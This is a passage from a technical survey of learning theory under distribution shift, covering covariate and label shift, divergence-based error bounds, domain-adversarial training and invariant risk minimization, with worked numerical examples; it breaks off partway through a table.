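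*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) covers unbounded inputs. Its transfer function is the average of p(x)^(−t) over test inputs, which grows as a larger share of them fall where training data are sparse. The largest t for which this average stays finite, t*, determines how fast the error shrinks. For functions with a bounded slope and n training examples, the squared error is of order n^(−t*), but never better than the usual n^[−2/(2 + d)].

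Suppose the input is a waiting time, exponentially distributed in both training and test, and the test mean is three times the training mean. V² and the transfer exponent are both infinite, but t* is 1/3, so 10,000 training examples give a squared error of order 0.046. One hundred test examples alone give about the same error. The two samples together give 0.022, because the training data are dense at short waiting times and the test data cover the long ones.

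### Inputs that training never produces

If a share u of test inputs lies where p(x) is zero, the reweighting identity covers only the remaining inputs, and

test risk = weighted training risk + u × (average loss on the missing inputs).

For 0-1 loss, that average can be anything from 0 to 1, so any bound must grow by u. In the pixel example u is 1, so there is no guarantee. The weighted error doesn't reveal the problem, because the sample contains none of the missing inputs. A partial check is to compute the average weight in training, which should be 1 but is 1 − u when inputs are missing.

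A region with a tiny probability in training is hardly easier to handle than one with zero probability. If a region has a probability of 1 in 100,000 in training and 10% at test, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of missing it entirely, and V² is at least 1,000. If the labeling rule is smooth, training data can still help at nearby test inputs that training doesn't cover, because the label probability can't differ much between nearby inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet obtain their usual rates in such cases, plus a penalty for the lack of overlap. One can also compare the distributions only through the hypotheses in the class, which requires no density ratio.

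### Estimating new class frequencies without labels

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces label shift with the example of a pneumonia detector. In the detector's training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but one January the detector flags 5% of patients. If the disease still looks the same on an X-ray, pneumonia must have become more common, but the true rate may not be 5%, because the detector makes mistakes.

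Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, corrects for those mistakes. A classifier's prediction depends on the true class only through the input. Under label shift, the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, so the classifier's rates of right and wrong answers within each class also stay the same. The share of test inputs that it assigns to class i is therefore

Σ over classes j of P(predicts i | true class j) × (new frequency of class j).

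We can estimate the first factor from labeled data held out from training, and the share on the left from unlabeled test data. With k classes, this gives k linear equations for the k unknown frequencies.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, and it flags 41% of test inputs. If π is the new frequency of positives, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41, so 0.7π = 0.21 and π = 30%. The classifier's test error is therefore 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, which we can calculate without any test labels. We can also adjust the classifier's predictions to the new class frequencies. If half of the training examples were positive, the class weights are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for positives and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for negatives. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by these weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 changes a 50% chance of disease to 30%.

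The method needs training examples of every class that occurs at test. The classifier may be inaccurate, but it must respond differently to different classes. In the two-class case, any sampling error in the share of flagged inputs is multiplied by 1/(0.9 − 0.2). With 1,000 test inputs, this error alone gives the estimate of 30% a standard error of about 2 percentage points. For a classifier that flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the standard error would be 16 points.

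With more classes, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures the same weakness. Each entry of the matrix is the probability of one combination of predicted and true class in training, and σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix can multiply the length of a vector. For n labeled training examples, m unlabeled test inputs and k classes, Lipton and colleagues show that, with high probability,

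‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²)·(‖w‖²·ln(n)/n + k·ln(m)/m),

where w is the vector of true class weights, ŵ its estimate and C a constant. With balanced training classes, σ is 0.35 for the better of the two classifiers above and 0.05 for the other, so the factor 1/σ² is about 49 times larger for the weaker one. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero and the equations have no unique solution.

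The theorem also requires n to exceed 80·ln(n)/σ², which is about 5,800 examples for the better classifier and 420,000 for the weaker one. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest class, so if only 0.1% of cases were pneumonia, the theorem would require about 1.7 billion examples. The method can work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Better estimates, and frequencies that keep changing

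In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation Under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) remove the need for a minimum sample size. They penalize large estimated departures from the original class frequencies and then apply only a fraction λ of the estimated change. The resulting classifier's excess test risk is at most the sum of three terms: a Rademacher-type bound for learning with known weights, (1 − λ) times the size of the true shift, and λ times the error in estimating that shift.

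If test data are scarce, the best choice is λ = 0, which means no correction. For a shift from 50% to 30% and 10,000 training examples, a rough version of their rule, without logarithmic factors, gives full correction once there are about 28 test inputs for the better classifier above, or 2,000 for the weaker one. On two image benchmarks, the estimated weights had errors up to ten times smaller than those of earlier methods when the shift was large and test inputs were plentiful.

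A maximum likelihood estimator uses the predicted probabilities instead of only the predicted classes. It finds the class weights that make the observed test inputs most probable. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that it converges to the right weights if the confusion matrix is invertible and the classifier is calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that 70% of the inputs to which the classifier gives a 70% chance of disease are diseased. In their experiments, the estimator's mean squared error was between a tenth and a half that of Black Box Shift Estimation. They attribute the advantage to the detail in the probabilities. When they gave maximum likelihood only the predicted classes, the two methods did about equally well.

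Black Box Shift Estimation doesn't need a calibrated classifier, but maximum likelihood can get the class frequencies wrong without one, even with unlimited data. In an example adapted from Garg and colleagues, a classifier is right 84% of the time in each of two balanced classes but always reports 95% confidence. If the frequency of one class falls to 30%, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to 35%.

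With many classes, a user may have at most a few hundred examples of each, and inverting the matrix can turn small errors in its entries into large errors in the estimated frequencies. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) lets similar classes, such as cars and buses, share information and reports a range of plausible frequencies instead of a single estimate.

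Class frequencies may also keep changing after deployment, as when a wildlife camera records different species in each season. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) address this in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, their learner receives a few unlabeled inputs and estimates the current class frequencies with Black Box Shift Estimation. It then weights the loss on each class in the original labeled data by these frequencies to estimate the current risk, which it uses to adjust the model.

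They bound dynamic regret, which compares the learner's total risk with that of the best model for each round rather than the best fixed model. Over T rounds, this regret is at most of order V_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V_T is the sum of all changes in the class frequencies from one round to the next. If V_T is 1, the bound on average excess risk per round is of order 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. If the frequencies change by a constant amount in every round, V_T and the regret bound both grow in proportion to T, so the average excess risk is no longer guaranteed to shrink. No algorithm can improve the order of this bound in general, although Bai and colleagues obtain a better bound for patterns that repeat, such as seasons.

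### Can unlabeled data show which assumption is wrong?

The covariate shift assumption fails when an unrecorded factor changes how labels depend on the recorded inputs. For example, patients at two hospitals may have identical recorded symptoms but different exposure to a disease. Unlabeled test data can't reveal this failure, because the assumption allows any distribution of test inputs. Such data can show a lack of overlap between training and test inputs, but detecting a change in the labeling rule requires test labels.

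The label shift assumption fails when a class changes its appearance, perhaps because of a new virus variant or a new scanner, or when a new class arrives. Unlabeled data can sometimes reveal this, because under label shift the test inputs must be a mixture of the old classes. The classifier that flags 90% of one class and 20% of the other would flag between 20% and 90% of any such mixture, so the assumption must be wrong if it flags 95% of test inputs. Finer predictions allow stricter checks. If a classifier gives medium scores to 30% of each class, then under label shift 30% of test inputs must get medium scores whatever the new class frequencies are, and a share of 50% would refute the assumption.

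Data that pass such a check can still fit both assumptions. Suppose that half of the training patients are ill, and that 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones cough. Among the test patients, 41% cough. Under label shift, 30% of test patients are ill, and a patient who coughs has a 66% chance of being ill. Under covariate shift, that chance stays at its training value of 82%, which implies that 40% of test patients are ill. We cannot tell which answer is right from unlabeled data on coughing, however much we collect.

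Knowing which variable causes the other can help us choose between the two assumptions. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf, associate label shift with predicting causes from their effects, such as diseases from symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. Since diseases cause coughs, label shift is the more natural assumption here, although an epidemic that also changed the symptoms would violate it. Labels for about 100 test patients who cough would usually be enough to tell a rate of 66% from one of 82%.

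## Can a distance between two distributions bound the error on the second?

A user who can't justify assuming covariate shift or label shift can instead measure the distance between the training and test distributions and add it to the training risk. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) first consider total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Total variation yields a bound, but they point out that no finite sample can estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions, and that it includes differences that can't affect the error of any hypothesis in the class.

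The example with odd training numbers and even test numbers illustrates the second problem. The set of odd numbers has probability 1 in training and 0 at test, so the total variation is 1, its highest possible value. But a threshold only separates low numbers from high ones, so it can't pick out the odd numbers. The numbers below any threshold have almost the same total probability under both distributions.

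### The bound and its proof

Ben-David and colleagues therefore compare the distributions only on sets of inputs where two hypotheses from the class H disagree. The HΔH-divergence is

d = 2 × the largest value, over h and h′ in H, of |P_train(h ≠ h′) − P_test(h ≠ h′)|.

Half of d is the most by which the disagreement rate of any two hypotheses can differ between training and test. For thresholds on the odd and even numbers, it is 1/500, or 0.002. Every hypothesis in the class then satisfies

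test risk ≤ training risk + d/2 + λ,

where λ is the joint error, the smallest sum of training risk and test risk that any single hypothesis achieves.

The proof compares the learned hypothesis h with h*, the hypothesis whose joint error is λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong at test, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The test risk of h is therefore at most the test risk of h* plus the probability that they disagree at test.
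2. By the definition of d, they disagree at most d/2 more often at test than in training.
3. In training they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most as often as their two training risks added together.

Adding these up gives the training risk of h, plus d/2, plus the training and test risks of h*, which sum to λ. The proof holds even for test inputs that could never appear in the training data.

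When all odd numbers have label 0, the rule "always 0" has no training error. If the even numbers also have label 0, the bound on its test risk is 0.002. If they have label 1 instead, λ rises from 0 to 0.998, which raises the bound to 1, the actual test risk.

The choice of hypothesis class affects both the distance d and λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) points out that d is always zero for a class with only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", and equals total variation for the class of all possible rules. The small class usually has a large λ, because neither of its rules is likely to be accurate. Enlarging a class never raises λ or lowers d.

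Unlike total variation, d can be estimated from unlabeled samples if the class has a finite VC dimension k. With m inputs from each distribution and confidence 1 − δ, the estimate requires an additional term of

4·√[(2k·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m].

For k = 3, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this term is already 0.32. A linear classifier with 1,600 features has k = 1,601, which raises the term to about 7. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 million unlabeled inputs from each distribution.

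### A classifier that tells the distributions apart

In practice, people estimate the divergence by training a domain classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. They ignore the original labels and label every training input 0 and every test input 1. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 when it makes no errors.

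A domain classifier with an error rate of 5% gives a divergence of 1.8, so the middle term of the bound is 0.9. Even if a predictor makes no errors in training and λ is zero, the theorem guarantees only that its test error is at most 90%. The domain classifier must be wrong 45% of the time for the middle term to fall to 0.1.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, the 2006 paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues that introduced the approach, reports such a value for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program was trained on financial news and tested on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, the estimated divergence was 1.796, which corresponds to a domain classifier with an error rate of about 5%. The paper compares these features with two sets of 200. One set consisted of random combinations of the original features. The other,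 from structural correspondence learning, described each feature by how often it occurs together with features that are common in both kinds of text.

| Features | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The features with the lowest test error also had low values in both of the other columns, as the theory suggests. But the original features had a test error of only 25% even though their divergence was close to the maximum of 2, so the bound is a poor estimate of the error. The random features had almost the same divergence as the best features but more than twice their test error.

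The estimate is also biased low, whereas a guarantee needs an upper limit on the HΔH-divergence. The trained domain classifier may not be the best one in its class, and Ben-David and colleagues note that even the best one gives only a lower limit. A domain classifier that separates the distributions therefore proves that the bound is loose, but the distributions may still be far apart when it fails.

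The same theory can be used to decide when to stop using the training data. Suppose a user minimizes a weighted average of the errors on the training data and on some labeled test examples. More training data reduce the sampling error but not the difference between the distributions. If A is the divergence term plus λ, then beyond about k/A² labeled test examples, giving any weight to the training data makes the bound worse, even if the training data are unlimited. In an experiment on product reviews, with k = 1,601 and A about 0.715, this threshold is 3,130 examples.

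### Smaller distances

The HΔH-divergence is defined for predictions that are either right or wrong. In 2009, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended it to other losses, including those for numerical predictions. Their measure, called the discrepancy, takes the average loss between two hypotheses' predictions on the training distribution and on the test distribution, and is the largest difference between these averages over all pairs of hypotheses. For 0-1 loss, it is half the HΔH-divergence.

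Suppose the hypotheses are lines through the origin with slopes between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss is the absolute error. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs between 0 and 2. Any two of these lines differ by at most 0.2 times the input, and the average input is 0.5 in training and 1 at test, so the discrepancy is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. The discrepancy is small even though half of the test inputs lie outside the training range, because lines with such similar slopes can't diverge much there.

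A later refinement uses the fact that the proof only ever compares h* with the hypothesis that was actually learned. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, defines this hypothesis-dependent discrepancy as the largest value, over f in the class, of

P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(h ≠ f).

The hypothesis-dependent discrepancy fixes h and counts only increases in disagreement from the training inputs to the test inputs. For example, suppose the hypotheses are thresholds, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5, because the thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half of the training inputs and all of the test inputs. If the learned threshold h is 0.25, the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy is 0.25.

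PAC-Bayes bounds apply to learners that spread probability over many hypotheses instead of picking one. One such bound uses the average disagreement between two hypotheses drawn at random from the learner's distribution, instead of the worst pair. Another multiplies a training-error term by a quantity based on the density ratio. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, both contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data, as do the HΔH bound and the discrepancy bounds.

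### Training features to hide the difference

The bound's middle term would vanish if a network turned inputs from both distributions into features that no domain classifier could tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a training method based on this idea. A feature extractor feeds both a label predictor, which learns from labeled training examples, and a domain classifier, which learns from the inputs of both distributions.

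Training adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier to reduce their own losses, and the feature extractor to reduce the label loss and increase the domain loss. Ganin and colleagues do this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, it multiplies the gradient by −1. A change to the feature extractor that would have made the domains easier to separate therefore makes them harder to separate.

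They tested a small version on 12 pairs of product categories, for example by training it on book reviews and then having it classify reviews of kitchen appliances. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. When both networks started from the features of a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, the averages were 81.3% and 80.3%.

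The autoencoder's features improved the ordinary network by about four points, although they made the two categories easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theory, because an upper limit on the error can rise while the error falls, though Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to be a contradiction. It means that a smaller divergence is not a reliable sign of better features.

On images the gains can be much larger. In a standard test, a network is trained on plain handwritten digits and tested on digits blended into color photographs. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, report that earlier work achieved over 55% accuracy by training on the plain digits alone, over 80% when unlabeled test images were added, and over 95% with labeled ones.

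### Zero training error, zero divergence and 100% test error

The bound has three terms, and domain-adversarial training reduces only two of them. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which this training reduces both terms to zero, but the model gets every test prediction wrong.

The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −0.5. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5, otherwise 0" is right on both distributions. Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every test input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label is 1 above 0.5 in training and 1 below 0.5 at test. For instance, the training input −0.2 has label 1, the test input 1.8 has label 0, and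 both become 0.8.

Any prediction for a feature value is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so the training error and the test error always add up to 100%, and a predictor with no training error is wrong on every test input. The theorem still holds. If the hypotheses are intervals, the transformation lowers the middle term from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. Unlabeled data can be used to estimate the middle term but not λ, so after the transformation they can't be used to detect the problem.

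Johansson and colleagues give an example where the feature extractor selects one of two variables. Each variable lies between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 if the second is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in training and the same sign at test. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both settings and predicts the training labels perfectly. At test, a rule based on the second variable is always right, and a rule based on the first is always wrong. Covariate shift holds and a perfect set of features exists, but a learner cannot tell from the data which variable it is.

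They also prove that choosing a feature extractor can never raise the divergence or lower λ, because it restricts the network to the smaller set of hypotheses that use its features.

### When class frequencies differ

If the class frequencies change, matching the features guarantees some errors. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. For any feature extractor and predictor, if J_labels, the distance between the label frequencies, is at least J_features, the distance between the feature distributions, then

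training risk + test risk ≥ ½·(J_labels − J_features)².

Suppose half of the training examples are positive but only 10% of the test examples are. J_labels is then about 0.38, and with perfectly matched features the two risks must add up to at least 7%.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result for this case. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, the predictor must flag the same share of inputs in both. If it flags half, it is wrong on at least 40% of test inputs, and if it flags 10%, it is wrong on at least 40% of training inputs. Whatever share it flags, the training and test risks add up to at least 40%, even if the original inputs allowed perfect predictions.

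Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit collections with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the test collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. This fits the theorem but doesn't show that the class frequencies caused the fall, because the collections also differ in how the digits look. The theorem also doesn't cover every failure. In their interval example, the classes are equally common in both distributions, so the lower bound is zero even though the two risks add up to 100%.

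Matching the feature distributions of the training and test sets can be harmful when no adaptation is needed. Suppose the training set contains all ten digits and the test set contains only some of them. Ordinary training already covers every test input, but matching would force the test images to take up the same feature values as images of all ten digits. Johansson and colleagues found that training on the labeled data alone often did better than matching in their examples.

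### Overlap without lost information

They propose to ask only that the training data cover the test data, not that the two distributions match. Their bound has the form

test risk ≤ weighted training risk + M × (support gap) + η.

The first term weights losses by the density ratio wherever training data are dense enough, and by 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss. The support gap, which unlabeled data can reveal, is how much more probability the test distribution has than the training distribution where training data are too sparse. The last term, η, is the additional test loss from the feature extractor discarding information that matters for the test labels.

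If the feature extractor is invertible, meaning that the original input can be recovered from the features, then η is zero. But an invertible map can't create overlap between inputs that had none. The map in the example by Zhao and colleagues creates perfect overlap by sending −0.2 and 1.8 to the same value, so the support gap is 0 but η is 1. Like λ, η can't be observed without test labels.

### What can't be measured or computed

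Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires labeled test data, and that a user with enough of it wouldn't need to adapt a classifier. A few hundred labeled test examples could also measure a predictor's test error directly, without the bound. For the product reviews, they treat λ as negligible because words like "excellent" and "disappointing" mean much the same in every category. This argument is plausible, but a domain classifier can't confirm it.

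Zhao and colleagues give a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labeling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. The bound holds if the labeling rules belong to the hypothesis class, which again can't be checked without test labels. Without such a condition, the example of the odd and even numbers would contradict the bound, because it has covariate shift and a divergence close to zero.

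Some methods reweight the training examples to make the discrepancy small, but this doesn't avoid the problem either. Stavropoulos points out that reweighting can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, much as changing the features can.

The middle term, the distance, can take too long to compute even when a modest sample contains enough information to estimate it. The domain classifier with the fewest errors would give the distance, but for halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary, even approximating that classifier's error rate is NP-hard, as Ben-David and colleagues note, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practical methods minimize a smoother loss instead, so they give only a lower limit on the distance. Faster tests exist if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

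### Shift multiaccuracy

The standard bound is loose even when the two distributions are identical. The discrepancy is then 0, but if the best hypothesis has an error rate of 10%, λ is 20% because it adds that hypothesis's error rates on the two distributions. Adding the training error gives a bound of 30% for a predictor whose actual error rate is 10%.

Stavropoulos removes the training error from this sum. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is the largest value, over f in the class, of

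P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(f is wrong).

If it is close to zero, then h disagrees with each hypothesis at test hardly more often than that hypothesis is wrong in training. This includes h*. The test risk of h is at most the test risk of h* plus the probability that the two disagree at test, so

test risk ≤ λ + shift multiaccuracy error.

The new quantity involves no test labels. It is at most the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy plus the multiaccuracy error, which is the new quantity computed on training inputs instead of test inputs. A known algorithm can make the multiaccuracy error as small as desired, given a good learner for the class. This leaves a bound of λ plus the discrepancy, or 20% in the example.

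The algorithm may have to return a randomized predictor. Suppose every input has label 1 with probability 90%, and the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". "Always 1" disagrees with "always 0" on every input, but "always 0" is wrong only 90% of the time, so the multiaccuracy error of "always 1" is 0.1. A predictor that answers 1 at random 90% of the time has a multiaccuracy error of zero. Without shift, its error is guaranteed to be at most 20%, compared with 30% for "always 1", but its actual error is 18%, compared with 10%. The randomness can help if the labels change. If every test label is 0, the random predictor is wrong 90% of the time, while "always 1" is always wrong.

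Stavropoulos also proves that the shift multiaccuracy error is exactly the largest amount by which the test risk can exceed λ, over all possible labelings of the test inputs, so no better bound of this form is possible for a given predictor. The bound still includes λ, however, and can be slow to compute. For halfspaces and Gaussian training inputs, certifying a shift multiaccuracy error of at most ε takes a broad family of algorithms time that grows at least as fast as the number of features raised to a power proportional to 1/ε.

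After the transformation in the example by Zhao and colleagues, the predictor with no training error has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero. Its test error is still 100%, because λ is 1.

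## Does good performance in several training environments guarantee it in a new one?

Labeled data from several sources can show that the relation between features and labels has changed, which unlabeled test inputs can't. Each source is called an environment and has its own distribution. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photos of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The usual practice of shuffling all the photos together hides this difference. A learner that keeps the environments separate can detect that the link between cows and grass varies, and can look for features whose link to the label does not. The hope is that such features will also work in an environment from which the learner has no data.

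### Why direct causes are stable

Suppose we want to predict the level of a river, Y, from upstream rainfall, X₁, and the reading of a gauge, X₂. If each quantity is measured from its average, a simple model is

Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + gauge error.

If the rainfall, the noise and the gauge error all have variance 1, the best linear prediction is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting from rainfall alone gives an error of 1. If the gauge later gets stuck at 10, the error of the combined predictor rises to about 26, while the error of the rainfall-only predictor stays at 1.

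Rainfall is a direct cause of the level, and the gauge reading is an effect. The equation for Y doesn't contain X₂, so changes to the gauge can't alter that equation. In general, the distribution of a label given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, as long as the change doesn't act on the label itself. If the noise is also independent of the causes, a predictor that uses all the causes correctly keeps the same average error. However, this predictor ignores the gauge even where the gauge works.

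### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a procedure for finding the direct causes:

1. For every subset of the input variables, fit a linear regression and test whether its coefficients and the distribution of its errors are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that a test at level α, such as 5%, doesn't reject.
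3. Return the variables that all the kept subsets have in common.

Suppose that in a second environment, the rainfall and the gauge error each have a variance of 4 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the procedure gives the following results.

| Variables used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | rejected |
| Rainfall | 1.0X₁ | 1.0X₁ | kept |
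| Gauge | 0.67X₂ | 0.56X₂ | rejected |
| Both | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂ | rejected |

It therefore returns rainfall. With probability at least 1 − α, every returned variable is a direct cause. This holds because the test keeps the true set of causes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the variables common to all kept subsets must belong to that set. The method needs no correction for the number of tests, even though 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

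The guarantee requires the label to be a linear function of its causes plus noise that is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) calls such assumptions restrictive, particularly the assumption that there are no unobserved common causes. Peters and colleagues have a version that allows unobserved common causes if the choice of environment doesn't affect those causes, but its test is much harder to compute.

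The procedure may also miss some or all of the causes. With a single environment it returns nothing, because the empty subset passes the test. It finds all the causes if, for example, the environments include a separate intervention on each input that fixes it at a value other than its mean. Fixing the inputs at their means may not be enough. Suppose the label is A + B plus noise, and B is −A plus a random term with the same distribution as A. Fixing A or B at its mean of zero leaves the distribution of the label unchanged, so the empty subset passes again.

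Returning an incomplete list of causes limits false claims about causation but doesn't guarantee good predictions. If the river also depends on snowmelt and the procedure returns only rainfall, a predictor based on rainfall can fail in a warm spring.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues look for stable features instead of stable input variables, because no single pixel causes the label "cow". A map Φ turns inputs into features, and a classifier w turns features into predictions. In their definition, Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single w has the lowest risk possible with those features in every environment. For squared loss and log loss, this means the expected label given the features is the same in every environment where those features occur. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses the Φ and w with the lowest total training risk among those that meet this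 condition.

Domain-adversarial training requires the features to have the same distribution in every environment, which would rule out rainfall in the example above. IRM allows the distribution of rainfall to vary. It also allows the amount of noise in the label to vary, whereas invariant causal prediction would reject even the true causes if that noise varied.

Finding the best w inside a search for the best Φ is hard, so the practical version uses a penalty. Φ now outputs the prediction itself, w is a single number that rescales it, and training minimizes the sum over environments of

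risk of Φ + c × (slope of the risk of w·Φ at w = 1)².

The slope is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the risk. In the river example, the best prediction from the gauge alone is 0.67X₂ in one environment and 0.56X₂ in the other. A compromise of 0.6X₂ is too small in the first and too large in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both, while predicting X₁ incurs no penalty in either.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for the linear case. They assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden variables, plus mean-zero noise that is independent of them. The d inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and others, which may be related to the label in any way, and a linear map can recover the first group from the inputs. If a predictor uses r linearly independent features, each a linear function of the inputs, and is invariant across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently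 different training environments, then it is invariant across all environments. With 100 inputs and 10 features, this takes more than 100 environments, each with enough data to determine its averages exactly. They found no similar theorem for nonlinear features.

The main experiment in Invariant Risk Minimization, Colored MNIST, uses only two training environments. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, but 25% of the labels are then flipped, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each label also has a color, red or green. A digit's color matches its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

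| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM did nearly as well as a network that never saw the colors. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. A user facing a truly new environment can't do this.

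### When there are too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which every feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. This dependence is the same in every environment for invariant features but varies between environments for spurious ones. The inputs are a linear mixture of both. Assuming unlimited data from each environment, they prove that IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, there is generally a predictor that uses spurious features, satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

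An example with two training environments and two spurious features shows why good performance in training doesn't guarantee it in a new environment. For label +1, the spurious features have means 1 and 3 in the first environment, and 3 and 1 in the second. For label −1, the means have the opposite sign, and all variances are 1. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum has mean 4 in both, so it looks invariant. Suppose the only feature that is actually invariant has mean 1. A classifier that uses it alone is wrong 16% of the time. The best classifier that also uses the sum is wrong only 0.1% of the time in training, but 99% of the time in a new environment where the spurious features have means −3 and −1. A third training environment with means 1 and 1 would have shown that the sum isn't invariant, because its mean there would be 2.

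This theorem doesn't rule out success when few features are spurious. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, color, and two training environments. Photographs may have thousands of spurious features, and few data sets come from thousands of environments.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves everywhere else like a predictor trained in the ordinary way on pooled data. With 1,000 spurious features, less than a trillionth of the training distribution can fall outside the region near the training data, so the predictor's penalty is close to zero and no realistic sample would distinguish it from the invariant predictor. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside that region. If the spurious features are also reversed strongly enough,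 the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

The environments would have to cover nearly all the possibilities to exclude such predictors, and ordinary training would then probably work too. The theorem shows that a bad, nearly optimal solution exists, but not that training finds it. As in the choice between x and x XOR y, the data don't determine which solution is learned, so the result depends on the learner's inductive bias. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, so the features can encode where the training data lie.

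### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that isn't caused by having too few environments. They reduce Colored MNIST to a label and two bits, all of which are +1 or −1. The label takes each value with equal probability. The first bit represents shape and differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second represents color and differs from the label with probability β, which is 20% and 25% in the two training environments and 90% at test.

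By symmetry, a predictor needs only two numbers: its output a when both bits are +1, and its output b when the shape is +1 and the color is −1. It ignores color if a = b. For squared loss, the slope in the practical penalty is zero when

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two values of β holds for all. Comparing the terms with β gives either a = b or a + b = 1.25. The first case contains the predictor we want, a = b = 0.8, and the useless one that always outputs 0. The second contains a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, and the same pair swapped. These two predictors depend on color, yet they pass the practical test in every environment, so adding environments cannot rule them out.

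The table gives half the mean squared error of each method's solution.

| Method | β = 20% | β = 25% | Test, β = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
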